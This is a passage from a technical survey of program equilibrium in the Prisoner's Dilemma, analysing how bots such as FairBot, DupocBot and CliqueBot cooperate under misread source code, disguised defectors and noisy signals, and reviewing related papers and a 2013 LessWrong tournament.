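Lowering α helps only if the beliefs give cooperators higher totals than defectors. If TauDupocBot's own code leads to a total of 0.85 and DefectBot's code to 0.3, any α above 0.3 and up to 0.85 will let TauDupocBot cooperate with its copy and defect against DefectBot. But if a disguised defector's code leads to a total of 0.9, any α low enough for TauDupocBot to cooperate with its copy will also make it cooperate with that defector.

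### Acting on beliefs without a proof

The repaired DupocBot still needs to prove a statement about probability. A program that can't prove anything about its opponent might instead cooperate when it considers the opponent's cooperation likely enough. Löb's theorem does not extend to such beliefs. The forum post *Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) illustrates this intuitively with someone who is confident that their belief about a statement is accurate but thinks the statement itself is improbable. Löb's theorem would require them to believe the statement.

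Payor's lemma, a related theorem with a shorter proof, is a possible substitute for Löb's theorem. Call a statement P self-fulfilling if P is true whenever it is provable. By Löb's theorem, if P is provably self-fulfilling, then P is provable. By Payor's lemma, if a system can prove "if P is provably self-fulfilling, then P is true", then it can prove P.

Another post, Abram Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), derives a version of the lemma that replaces "provable" with "more probable than some fixed level". The derivation assumes only that provable statements have high probability, and that a statement is at least as probable as anything that provably implies it. Demski left open whether these assumptions are consistent with the other rules of probability when a system reasons about its own beliefs. Yudhister Kumar claimed to settle this in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic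 Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), but a commenter objected that one of the argument's assumptions was false, and Kumar later called the post's framing somewhat confused. In the 2025 post, Demski had still not found a way to turn the lemma into a decision procedure for programs that act on probabilities.

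## Does either kind of robustness imply the other?

Neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. The ε-grounded FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with many different programs, but when two copies of such a bot can misread each other, they may cooperate 99 per cent of the time, half the time or never. Conversely, a modified CliqueBot can tolerate almost any random misreading and still defect against every program except its own copy.

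Robustness to opponent diversity implies robustness to misreading under one condition. That condition and the CliqueBot figures follow from the definitions and stated assumptions, not from a published source.

### Misreading one cooperative program as another

Let K be a mutually cooperative set, and suppose two players submit programs p and q from K. The channel N may change each program's text before the other program reads it. Assume that the changed text is always another member of K and that errors occur only in play. Then p and q each read a member of K, and both cooperate because they cooperate with every member of K.

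The size of the change doesn't matter. If DupocBot plays a copy of itself but receives the code of an ε-grounded FairBot, it is completely wrong about its opponent but still cooperates.

Now suppose that each text leaves K with probability δ. Each program still cooperates whenever the text it receives is in K, so it cooperates with probability at least 1 − δ. By the payoff formula, each player earns at least 3 − 3δ, or 2.97 if δ is 0.01.

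Many ordinary misreadings meet the condition. Suppose K consists of an ε-grounded FairBot and every version of it with different spacing, comments or variable names. All these versions behave alike, so they cooperate with one another, and a channel that changes only those features always outputs a program in K. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about players who actually submit different code. If a program always plays one action in an equilibrium of their simulation-based programs, replacing it with any other program that plays that action against them leaves everyone's expected payoff unchanged. The simulating programs respond the same way when the channel, rather than the player, makes the change.

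A channel that renames a variable everywhere does no harm, but one that misspells it in one place may produce a program that doesn't run.

The same condition gives CliqueBot almost no protection. Its largest K contains only CliqueBot itself, so any change to the text takes it outside K, and δ is the probability that the text changes at all.

Whether a misreading stays inside K can also depend on which program is reading. Suppose the channel changes one digit of a FairBot's ε, from 0.01 to 0.21. Another FairBot still cooperates with the program it reads. But a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 defects, because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot at least 90 per cent of the time, and the misread FairBot would do so only 79 per cent of the time.

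The bound of 1 − δ holds only if errors are confined to actual play. The definition of K describes what programs do when the opponents they simulate or reason about read correctly, so it gives no guarantee when those opponents can misread too. If errors can occur at every reading, two FairBots with ε = δ = 0.01 cooperate only half the time, and a DupocBot that requires certainty never cooperates with its copy, however small δ is.

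The condition also doesn't ensure that cooperation is an equilibrium. If a channel replaces every program's text with CooperateBot's, then FairBot, DupocBot and CooperateBot always cooperate with one another, as the condition predicts. But opponents also read DefectBot as CooperateBot, so a player who submits it earns 4. This is an extreme case of the undetectable deviations described by Duclaux and colleagues, who prove that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium when both players have such deviations.

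### One letter from cooperation to defection

The condition often fails because theorems about opponent diversity cover programs people might choose to write, not the texts that errors might produce. Oesterheld's compatibility theorem covers four designs. The theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* covers an infinite class of programs, all of which cooperate whenever a short enough proof of the opponent's cooperation exists.

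Even in this large class, misreading one letter can make a member look like a program outside it. CooperateBot belongs to the class because it cooperates whatever proofs exist. The paper writes it as a single instruction, "return C". A reader who gets the last letter wrong sees "return D", which is DefectBot and lies outside the class.

If each character can be any of 95 printable ones, a program of 200 characters has 18,800 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one character. Some of these neighbours behave like the original, some don't run, and some do the opposite of what the original does. A set of cooperative programs can include many ingenious designs without any of these neighbours.

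Similarity between two programs' source code is therefore a poor guide to whether they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that two DupocBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, in which case they may share very little text. The code for CooperateBot and DefectBot differs by one letter, yet they act differently against every opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, that a program and its transpose always choose opposite actions against each other. The transpose is the program obtained by exchanging C and D everywhere in the original's code, including in the statements it tries to prove. Because their axioms treat the two letters symmetrically, exchanging the letters in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, and wherever one returns C, the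 other returns D.

Therefore, no mutually cooperative set can contain both a program and its transpose, even though their source code can be very similar. DupocBot mentions an action only three times, once in the statement it tries to prove and once in each of its two possible answers. Swapping C and D in those three places turns it into CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

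When DupocBot meets CUPOD, exactly one of them cooperates. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. This settles a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. It also means that if DupocBot misreads a copy of itself as CUPOD, it defects, even though CUPOD would have cooperated with it.

The theorem covers programs that don't randomise, but a similar change also affects FairBot. Suppose a FairBot reads its copy correctly except that line 2 says "return Defect". The program it simulates now defects outright with probability ε and otherwise copies FairBot. If FairBot cooperates with probability x, the simulated program cooperates with probability (1 − ε)x, so

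x = ε + (1 − ε)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − ε).

For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.50. One misread word lowers FairBot's probability of cooperating in that match from 1 to about one half, even if the simulated program makes no errors of its own.

### Why unexploitable programs must raise false alarms

A more flexible program can't avoid all of these failures. An unexploitable program has to defect when it reads DefectBot's code. It reads the same text whether a player submitted DefectBot or the channel turned a cooperative program's code into DefectBot's, so it has to defect in both cases.

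The same applies to any other text that would defect against the reader. An unexploitable program's false alarm rate is therefore at least the probability that the channel turns its cooperative opponent into such a text. Cooperating with more designs cannot bring the rate below this level, because no mutually cooperative set contains DefectBot.

A program can reduce these false alarms only by sometimes cooperating with DefectBot, as the ε-grounded FairBot and CooperateBot do.

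### A CliqueBot that tolerates errors

The opposite question is whether robustness to observation error brings robustness to opponent diversity, and CliqueBot is a natural place to start. Suppose CliqueBot's code has 200 characters and a reader gets each one wrong independently with probability 0.01. The reader gets the whole text right with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate 13 per cent of the time and earn 1.27 each.

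A program that ignores harmless changes does better on this channel only if most of the code is harmless to change. If 150 of the 200 characters are in comments, the other 50 all arrive intact about 61 per cent of the time.

CliqueBot can deal with the errors more directly by accepting small differences:

```
1  count the characters in which the opponent's code differs from this code
2  if the count is at most 8:
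3      return Cooperate
4  return Defect
```

The channel changes an average of two characters per reading, and it changes more than eight only about once in 4,700 readings. Two copies of this tolerant CliqueBot therefore cooperate about 99.98 per cent of the time and earn almost exactly 3 each.

The calculation assumes that errors replace characters without adding or removing any. One extra space near the start would shift everything after it and raise the count far above eight. The program could handle such errors by computing the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

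More seriously, the program now tolerates deliberate changes too. A player can copy the tolerant CliqueBot and change the action in line 3 to "Defect", a one-character edit if the code uses C and D for the actions. The new program always defects, but a tolerant CliqueBot accepts it 99.9 per cent of the time. The defector earns almost 4 and its opponent almost nothing, so two tolerant CliqueBots are not in equilibrium.

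Requiring an exact match on only the characters that matter has two problems. If 20 characters matter, all of them arrive intact only 82 per cent of the time. The designer would also have to show that no change to the remaining characters could make the program defect, which requires reasoning about how programs behave instead of just comparing their texts.

### When tolerance can work

A tolerant agent isn't always exploitable. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies players who submit only a threshold. Each player's agent sees only the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise, and cooperates if this sum is no higher than its own threshold. In one example, the payoffs are the same as here and each player's noise is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. Two agents with thresholds of 1 always cooperate.

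Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most 1/2. Its agent now cooperates only if d plus the noise is at most 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d. The other agent cooperates if d plus the noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − d. The first player therefore earns

1 + 3(1 − d) − (1 − 2d) = 3 − d.

So defecting more often lowers the player's own payoff. Since neither lowering the threshold further nor raising it helps, the two thresholds of 1 form an equilibrium.

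The rule works because a player that defects more also looks more different. In the tolerant CliqueBot, by contrast, changing one character is enough to turn a program that cooperates with its copy into one that always defects.

Even with thresholds, the kind of noise matters. If the noise has no upper limit, two agents are certain to cooperate with each other only if both cooperate whatever number they see, and such a pair isn't an equilibrium. The paper therefore concludes that no fully cooperative equilibrium exists under such noise.

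An appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also covers tags that have no connection to behaviour. Each player submits a tag from 1 to 100 and a policy that sees only the other player's tag. In every equilibrium both policies always defect, because a defector can submit any tag. The tolerant CliqueBot has much the same weakness, since a defector can keep 199 of CliqueBot's 200 characters as a tag and change the remaining one to defect.

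### Decoding to the nearest program

CliqueBot can be both tolerant and safe if players have fewer programs to choose from. Suppose they may submit only programs from a fixed library that both of them know, as in the experiments of Duclaux and colleagues. Suppose also that every program in the library has 200 characters and that any two differ in at least 17 of them. A decoding CliqueBot works as follows:

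```
1  find the library program closest to the code received
2  if it is this program:
3      return Cooperate
4  return Defect
```

The number 17 comes from error-correcting codes. If the channel changes at most eight characters, the delivered text still differs from every other library program in at least nine places, so the closest program is the submitted one. Two decoding CliqueBots therefore cooperate at least 99.98 per cent of the time.

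The one-character edit no longer works, because the edited program isn't in the library. A reader can mistake a defector in the library for CliqueBot only if the channel changes at least nine of the characters in which the two programs differ. On this channel, the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. A player who switches to a defector therefore earns about 1 instead of 3, and the pair is an equilibrium.

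The programs are easy to space out. One could end with a comment of 17 A's, the next with 17 B's, and so on. This spacing protects only against errors in the channel, while protection against the opponent comes from the limit on what players may submit. Without that limit, a defector could include the 17 A's too.

Someone must enforce that limit, which requires reading the submitted programs correctly. They could then tell each program which opponent it faces. The library makes most sense when a trusted party checks the programs in advance and the errors occur later, when the programs read each other.

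### Robust to error, but not to other designs

The decoding CliqueBot withstands observation error, but it cooperates with no more designs than the original does. It identifies almost every opponent correctly and then defects unless the opponent is a copy of itself.

Suppose the library contains DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 and the decoding CliqueBot. If all five decode what they read and an opponent is equally likely to be any of them, CliqueBot averages about 1.41. It gets 3 against its copy, 1.03 against FairBot and 1 against each of the others. DupocBot averages about 2.6 because it cooperates with every program except CliqueBot.

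The gap comes from line 2, not from the decoding. If DupocBot decodes the text before searching for a proof, it cooperates at least 99.98 per cent of the time with each of the four designs in Oesterheld's theorem when errors occur only in play. Decoding returns most misread texts to the mutually cooperative set, so δ falls to the rate at which decoding fails. Decoding also helps an ε-grounded FairBot. Two copies with ε = 0.01 would cooperate about 98 per cent of the time, even with errors at every reading.

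*Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) presents a model with the same strength and weakness as the decoding CliqueBot. Each player chooses a code of conduct, which specifies how everyone should respond to a private signal. The signal indicates, with some errors, whether the players have chosen the same code. Under one code, a player cooperates if the signal is "same" and defects if it is "different".

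In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 instead of 3, and a lone defector gets 6. Let a be the chance that the signal wrongly indicates different codes, and m the chance that it wrongly indicates the same code. Two players who follow the code get 5 − 4a each, and a player who always defects against one of them gets 1 + 5m. Following the code is therefore an equilibrium if m is at most 4(1 − a)/5. If a is 0.1, it remains an equilibrium even when the signal fails to detect different codes 72 per cent of the time.

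But the signal doesn't show what a player with a different code will do. Someone who always cooperates triggers "different" exactly as often as someone who always defects, and faces the same punishment. As with CliqueBot, cooperation can survive a lot of noise and still exclude players who cooperate in any other way.

### Five programs compared

The table compares five programs on both kinds of robustness. The two CliqueBot rows use the 200-character channel with a 1 per cent error rate per character. The FairBot and DupocBot rows use a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per reading, with no misses, so their percentages are not directly comparable with CliqueBot's. At that false alarm rate, an ordinary CliqueBot would also cooperate with its copy 99 per cent of the time. The last column assumes that the channel leaves no harmless marks, such as an added comment, that would let an opponent recognise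 the real match.

| Program | Does it cooperate with different designs that it reads correctly? | How often two copies cooperate: error in play only | How often two copies cooperate: error at every reading | Are two copies in equilibrium under these errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | No, only with exact copies | 13% | 13%, since it simulates nothing | Yes |
| Decoding CliqueBot | No, only with its copy | At least 99.98% | At least 99.98%, since it simulates nothing | Yes, if players can submit only library programs |
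| ε-grounded FairBot (ε = 0.01) | Yes, including DupocBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot | 99% | 50%, if errors are independent | Very nearly with error in play only; no with error at every reading |
| DupocBot | Yes, including CIMCIC, PrudentBot and FairBot | 99%, if its proofs ignore errors | 99% if it accepts a 0.99 probability of cooperation; 0% if it requires certainty | Yes, unless it requires certainty with error at every reading, when a switch to CooperateBot raises a player's payoff from 1 to 2.97 |
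| CooperateBot | Yes, but some of them, such as PrudentBot, defect against it | 100% at any error rate | 100% at any error rate | No, because DefectBot earns 4 against it |

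## When is cooperation still an equilibrium under misreading?

Cooperation can remain an equilibrium even if programs misread each other 40 per cent of the time, as long as defectors still look different from cooperators on average. But if a player can submit a defecting program that looks exactly like a cooperative one, cooperation is not an equilibrium at any error rate, even zero.

### How much error cooperation can survive

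Suppose both players submit programs that cooperate when they read the opponent as cooperative and defect otherwise. Each raises a false alarm about the other with probability a, so each cooperates with probability 1 − a. By the payoff formula, each player earns

1 + 3(1 − a) − (1 − a) = 3 − 2a.

The opponent's program mistakes DefectBot for a cooperator with probability m, so a player who switches to DefectBot earns 1 + 3m. The switch doesn't pay if 3 − 2a ≥ 1 + 3m, which simplifies to

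2(1 − a) ≥ 3m.

If both errors are equally likely, the condition holds up to an error rate of 0.4.

| False alarm rate (a) | Miss rate (m) | Payoff of each cooperating player | Payoff from switching to DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The condition can also be written as m ≤ ⅔(1 − a), which means that cooperation is an equilibrium if the opponent cooperates with a defector at most two-thirds as often as with a cooperator. This is why cooperation is still an equilibrium in the last row, although it hardly ever happens. With no false alarms, the limit on m is 2/3, the same as the limit on ε for an ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

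The condition for Block and Levine's codes of conduct has the same form, but with a larger benefit from cooperation. If cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the opponent G, the condition is (G − 1)(1 − a) ≥ Gm. In their example G = 5, so when a = m, cooperation is still an equilibrium at error rates up to 4/9. As G grows, this maximum approaches 1/2, the error rate at which a reading carries no information.

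Codes of conduct reward only copies, but the calculation doesn't require this. It also applies to programs that read every member of a mutually cooperative set as cooperative, as long as a and m describe how accurately they do so.

The condition covers only a switch to DefectBot. Two FairBots with ε = δ = 0.01 and errors at every reading meet it easily, since a is about 0.5 and m is 0.01. But they aren't in equilibrium, because FairBot cooperates much more often with CooperateBot than with its own copy. The condition is enough for equilibrium if the opponent cooperates with no program more often than 1 − a, and cooperates at most m of the time with any program that cooperates less than the agreed one.

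### A defector that reads like a cooperator

Now suppose a player can submit a disguised DefectBot. It always defects, but the opponent reads it as cooperative exactly as often as it reads a real cooperator that way. The opponent therefore cooperates with probability 1 − a, and the player who submitted the disguised program earns

1 + 3(1 − a) = 4 − 3a.

A player who uses the disguise earns 1 − a more than by cooperating, and so has an incentive to use it unless a is 1, in which case nobody cooperates anyway. Reducing false alarms strengthens this incentive, because the gain rises from 0.6 when a is 0.4 to 1 when a is 0.

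The miss rate in the condition must therefore be the rate for the hardest-to-detect defector. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium when the reader misreads each program 40 per cent of the time, but not when it always misses one defector that opponents can find.

Block and Levine suggest that a program with limited capacity could compare a random sample of lines instead of the whole code. Suppose a cooperative program has three lines, and changing any one of them can turn it into a defector. A reader that checks one line at random misses the change 2/3 of the time, which is just low enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. A reader that always checks the first line does the same amount of work, but the opponent can change the second line and never be caught.

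A player can also disguise some of its defections as errors. If a is 0.1, a player might submit a program that deliberately misreads its opponent half the time. If the opponent still reads this program as cooperative 90 per cent of the time, the player earns 3.2 instead of 2.8, while the opponent's payoff falls from 2.8 to 1.6. To prevent this, a program has to judge how carefully its opponent reads, as well as what its opponent does after reading.

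Block and Levine point out that it takes memory and skill to write a disguised program, one that seems the same as another but behaves differently. They expect such fraud mainly when one player knows that the other is a weaker programmer. In the game used here, a disguise isn't worth using if it lowers the player's payoff by more than 1 − a per match.

### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, where programs receive beliefs about each other instead of code, a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action, there is a substitute program that

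1. gives the opponent's program the same belief as the original would, and
2. takes the chosen action when it receives the given belief.

Their Theorem 2.11 concerns pure equilibria, in which each player submits one program instead of choosing among several at random. If both players have undetectable deviations, these equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

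To see why, suppose programs p and q are in equilibrium and both cooperate.

1. Let r be the belief that p receives about q. By the definition, there is a program p′ that looks the same to q as p does, but defects when it receives r.
2. The first player switches from p to p′. Since q receives the same belief as before, it still cooperates.
3. Since q itself hasn't changed, p′ receives r and defects.
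4. The first player now earns 4 instead of 3, so p and q were not in equilibrium.

The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player could gain by changing its action alone. This holds for all programs, so neither accepting a wider variety of opponents nor accepting only copies can sustain such an outcome. Conversely, programs that ignore their input still reproduce every pure equilibrium of the original game.

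In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate undetected. The appendix to Duclaux and colleagues' paper shows that in any pure equilibrium this player must play a best reply, which is to defect. The other player would get 0 by cooperating and can guarantee itself 1 with DefectBot, so it defects too.

The definition is demanding because it requires a substitute for every program. Duclaux and colleagues note that at least two programs must therefore produce each belief, one for each action, so there can be at most half as many distinct beliefs as programs. A particular equilibrium can fail with far less misreading, though. If a reader can identify every program except that one defector looks like CliqueBot, two CliqueBots are not in equilibrium. But two CliqueBots are in equilibrium if CliqueBot is the only program the reader can identify, even though all other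 programs look alike.

The argument also holds for random errors. If the channel garbles a cooperative program and its defecting substitute in the same way, the opponent cooperates with both equally often. By the payoff formula, a player who cooperates with probability x then gains x by switching to the substitute.

Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more information always makes more outcomes stable, although cooperation in their experiments generally increased with transparency. More information exposes some deviations, but it also changes the programs' inputs and so may change how they act.

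### Why it matters that a program is bound to its response

Kyle Bagwell's result in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, that slight noise can eliminate the advantage of moving first, seems to point to a much more fragile kind of cooperation. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
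|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays B | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns more from B whatever the follower does, while the follower wants to match the leader. If they move at the same time, both play B and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays A, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

If the follower sees the wrong move even 1 per cent of the time, this is no longer an equilibrium. A follower who is sure the leader will play A dismisses any report of B as an error, so the leader can switch to B and get 6. In the only pure equilibrium, both play B.

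Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. They show that the game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome without noise. With 1 per cent noise, the leader plays A 99 per cent of the time. A report of B is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is willing to act on it about half the time. This keeps the leader from playing B more often, and the leader earns about 4.99. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate.

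A follower bound in advance to match whatever it sees would not need this delicate balance. With 1 per cent noise, the leader would earn 4.98 from A and 4.02 from B, so it would play A. This works at any accuracy of at least 75 per cent, the same limit as for the mixed equilibrium. The bound follower gets 1.99 on average instead of 2, because it sometimes acts on a false report. A follower who can reconsider would gain that 0.01 by ignoring reports of B, which would give the leader a reason to play B.

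A program is bound to its response in the same way, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the player who submits it faces a different temptation. Defecting after a false alarm raises the player's payoff by 1 compared with cooperating, so the player has no reason to ignore alarms and is instead tempted to submit a program that defects even without one. The player is deterred because the opponent reads the program and may respond to the change. Bagwell's leader never sees the follower's rule, so the follower can change it undetected. Cooperation therefore requires a program to be visible to its opponent as well as binding.

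Other work also suggests that commitment survives small errors. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, 1996) show that in almost all games with leaders and followers, at least one outcome predicted without noise is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when noise is small. Huck and Müller (*Perfect versus imperfect observability*, 1998) tested a game like Bagwell's on students, with 20 leaders at each noise level. With 1 per cent noise, 13 leaders chose the equivalent of A in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14.

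These results hold whether or not the players are alike, because the follower responds to what the leader does, whatever kind of leader it is.

### Learning the opponent's strategy or learning nothing

So far, players could not tell a misreading from a correct reading. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) study a milder problem, in which players know when they have failed to read each other. Two people choose strategies and then talk. Each learns the other's strategy with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. The payoffs are the same as here.

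Their strategy "nice_q" cooperates if it recognises another nice_q and defects if it recognises anything else. If it learns nothing, it cooperates with probability q. Two players who use it each cooperate with probability p + q(1 − p), while a constant defector gets cooperation from nice_q with probability q(1 − p). Putting these into the condition 2(1 − a) ≥ 3m gives

q ≤ 2p/(1 − p).

If p is at least 1/3, q can be 1. The players then cooperate even when they learn nothing, so they always cooperate. If p is 0.2, q can be at most 0.5, so each player cooperates 60 per cent of the time and both do so 36 per cent of the time. Bachi and colleagues prove that when the two players' chances of learning are independent, no other symmetric equilibrium achieves more cooperation. They also show that a higher p then never removes an equilibrium payoff, because players can act as though they had learned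 nothing.

Nice_q cooperates reliably only with exact copies. Bachi and colleagues give the example of nice_½ and nice_⅓, which defect when they recognise each other. They cooperate only when they fail to recognise each other, so they cooperate less when they have better information.

The threshold of 1/3 doesn't depend on this narrowness, however. The following variant of DupocBot, which does not come from a published source, gives the same benefit of the doubt but accepts other designs:

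```
1  if nothing is known about the opponent:
2      return Cooperate
3  if there is a proof that the opponent always cooperates with this program,
       whether or not the opponent learns what it is facing:
4      return Cooperate
5  return Defect
```

Two such programs always cooperate, by the usual argument from Löb's theorem. Requiring certainty does no harm here because a program that learns nothing still cooperates, unlike one that misreads its copy as a defector. An opponent that doesn't always cooperate gets cooperation only when the program learns nothing, so it earns at most 1 + 3(1 − p). This is no more than 3 if p is at least 1/3, so the pair is then an equilibrium. The program also cooperates with CooperateBot and with differently written versions of itself.

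### Recognising one's own kind

An equilibrium only has to withstand one player switching strategies at a time. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 2001) studies which strategies last in a population where players imitate success. In each period, one player reconsiders and usually adopts the best-performing strategy in use, sometimes copies another player at random, and very rarely tries something new. Before each match, players receive signals about whether they are using the same strategy.

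A strategy takes over in the long run if it outperforms each rival in every population made up of just the two, as long as the rival's share is at most half. With perfect signals, the winning strategy cooperates with copies of itself and punishes everyone else.

With noisy signals, the winning strategy responds as if half the population were using a different strategy, even when everyone is using the same one. In the game used here, it cooperates after a "same" signal only if copies produce that signal more than twice as often as other strategies do, which means

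1 − a > 2m.

Suppose half the population are recognisers, who cooperate after a "same" signal, and half are constant defectors. The recognisers' average payoff is 1 + (1 − a) − m/2 and the defectors' is 1 + 3m/2, so the recognisers do better exactly when 1 − a > 2m. If the two error rates are equal, the recognisers do better only when that rate is below 1/3. When it is between 1/3 and 0.4, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but the population eventually settles on defection.

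Besides preventing cooperation, poor signals can leave players worse off than they would be with no signals. In one example, players can trade, refrain from trading, or accept a loss to harm each other. With signals of intermediate quality, they refrain from trading after a "same" signal and harm each other after a "different" one.

Levine and Pesendorfer also consider a strategy that can look like any other. Adding it eliminates cooperation in the long run, just as a disguised DefectBot does in a program game.

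Their successful strategies reward only copies of themselves, so two versions that differ in an irrelevant detail don't reward each other. The population usually uses one version at a time, but during the occasional shifts from one to another, players with different versions punish each other.

When the game is repeated, such recognition can be less accurate. Block and Levine consider players who never raise false alarms and play twice. After a "different" signal, each defects in both rounds. After a "same" signal, each cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's first move. A deviator now does best by cooperating in the first round and defecting in the second. But if the signal exposes the deviator, the opponent defects from the start and the deviator's early cooperation earns nothing. The signal therefore has to expose a deviator 10 per cent of the time instead of 20 with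 Block and Levine's payoffs, and one time in six instead of one in three with the payoffs used here. Over ten rounds, one time in 22 is enough if players stop cooperating for good after any defection.

### Cooperating on one noisy number

Agents that cooperate only with copies of themselves use an all-or-nothing test. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, instead studies threshold agents. Each agent sees a single noisy measure of how different the agents are, and cooperates if it is no higher than the agent's own threshold.

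Suppose the noise is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum w. With the payoffs used here, any two equal thresholds above 0 and up to w form an equilibrium. Players always cooperate when both thresholds are w, and cooperate half the time when both are w/2. This holds for any w, because players can raise their thresholds to allow for more noise.

The shape of the noise matters more. If cooperating gives the opponent a benefit of 2 rather than 3 and the noise has a single peak, equilibrium thresholds must be equal and can't lie above the peak. So if the noise follows a bell curve, the two agents cooperate at most half the time, however narrow the curve is. With a benefit of 3, the limit is about 96 per cent, calculated numerically.

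The limit arises because noise values far above the peak are rare. If a player lowers a high threshold by d, the measured difference also grows by d, so its agent's cut-off for the noise falls by 2d, while the opponent's falls by only d. Noise values are more common closer to the peak, so the extra drop of d lets the player defect much more often while the opponent reacts only a little.

These agents tolerate near-copies, but they reward similarity rather than cooperation. If a player raises its threshold above the opponent's, its own agent doesn't cooperate more, because the measured difference grows by the same amount, and the opponent's agent cooperates less. A player is therefore punished for departing from the shared threshold even when the new threshold is more lenient.

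If the number is always the same, the agents learn nothing from it and the game has only its ordinary equilibria. With a suitable measure of difference, the agents can reach every outcome in which both players get more than their minimax payoffs, even if the measure takes only the values 0 and 1.

More natural similarity measures narrow this range. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, copies score at least as high as any other pair, and an agent can learn little from a high score about what the other will do. Then, in symmetric, additively separable games like the one used here, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, because a player getting less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. With full code-reading, unequal bargains are also possible, such as the one that gives the players 3.4 and 1.8.

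Neural networks can partly learn this kind of cooperation. The researchers trained pairs of networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection −5. When they only trained each network in turn to do well against the other, the pairs generally defected in all 26 runs. When they first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, with an average payoff of about −2.8. The networks cooperated almost fully after this first stage but cooperated less after training against each other.

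Similarity can also support cooperation without any reaction from the opponent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) proposes an equilibrium concept in which a player considering a change of strategy treats this as evidence that similar players will change too. Exact copies then play whichever shared strategy is best for them all, and near-copies come close to it. In the game used here, defecting gains a player 1, but the player loses 3 if the opponent also switches to defecting. A player who reasoned this way would cooperate if it thought the opponent had at least a 1/3 chance of switching too.

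## What have tournaments and simulations tested?

Tournaments in which programs can read each other's source code test how well a program handles varied opponents, because other people wrote the programs it meets. In the best-documented tournament, the winner ignored its opponents' code. There is less evidence on robustness to misreading. One study measures how often language models misjudge a program, and another varies how much programs know about their opponents. Neither study tests what programs do when random errors have changed the code they read.

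### A tournament won by random play

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports on a 21-entry tournament held on the forum LessWrong. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. Every program played every other program once, but never a copy of itself, and the highest total score won.

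Margaret Sy won with 39 points, and the next two entries scored 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's program defected about 80 per cent of the time.

Luck played a large part in the ranking. Three players submitted CooperateBots, which behave identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. That four-point spread is wider than the gap between first and third place. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times, the three CooperateBots each averaged about 26.1. Quinn's program came first with an average of 37.08, selbram's came second with 36.15, and Sy's fell to third with 34.95.

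Neither of these programs cooperated much. Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots, but against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. This gained Quinn no points but lowered a rival's total. Players in a program game care only about their own payoffs, so they have no reason to do this.

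The program by selbram was a variant of MimicBot, the 2013 forum version of the ε-grounded FairBot. It added a check on whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. In the comments, selbram says they had expected many more MimicBots and more mutual cooperation. In the official run, the program defected in every match.

The tournament is therefore weak evidence of how FairBot would do among programs that reward cooperation. In the game used here, a program that cooperates 20 per cent of the time earns about 1.4 against a FairBot with a small ε, while one that always cooperates earns 3. Sy's program met few opponents of that kind. It also benefited from its randomness, which made simulations of it unreliable.

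### Checking for words

Many entries judged their opponents by superficial features of their code. The program that came last, with 20 points, cooperated with selbram's program because its code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that prints its own code. It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot's code contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread".

In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls a tournament with a disguised winner, which may be this one. If so, he misremembers the winner, because Sy's program didn't depend on passing any opponent's text check.

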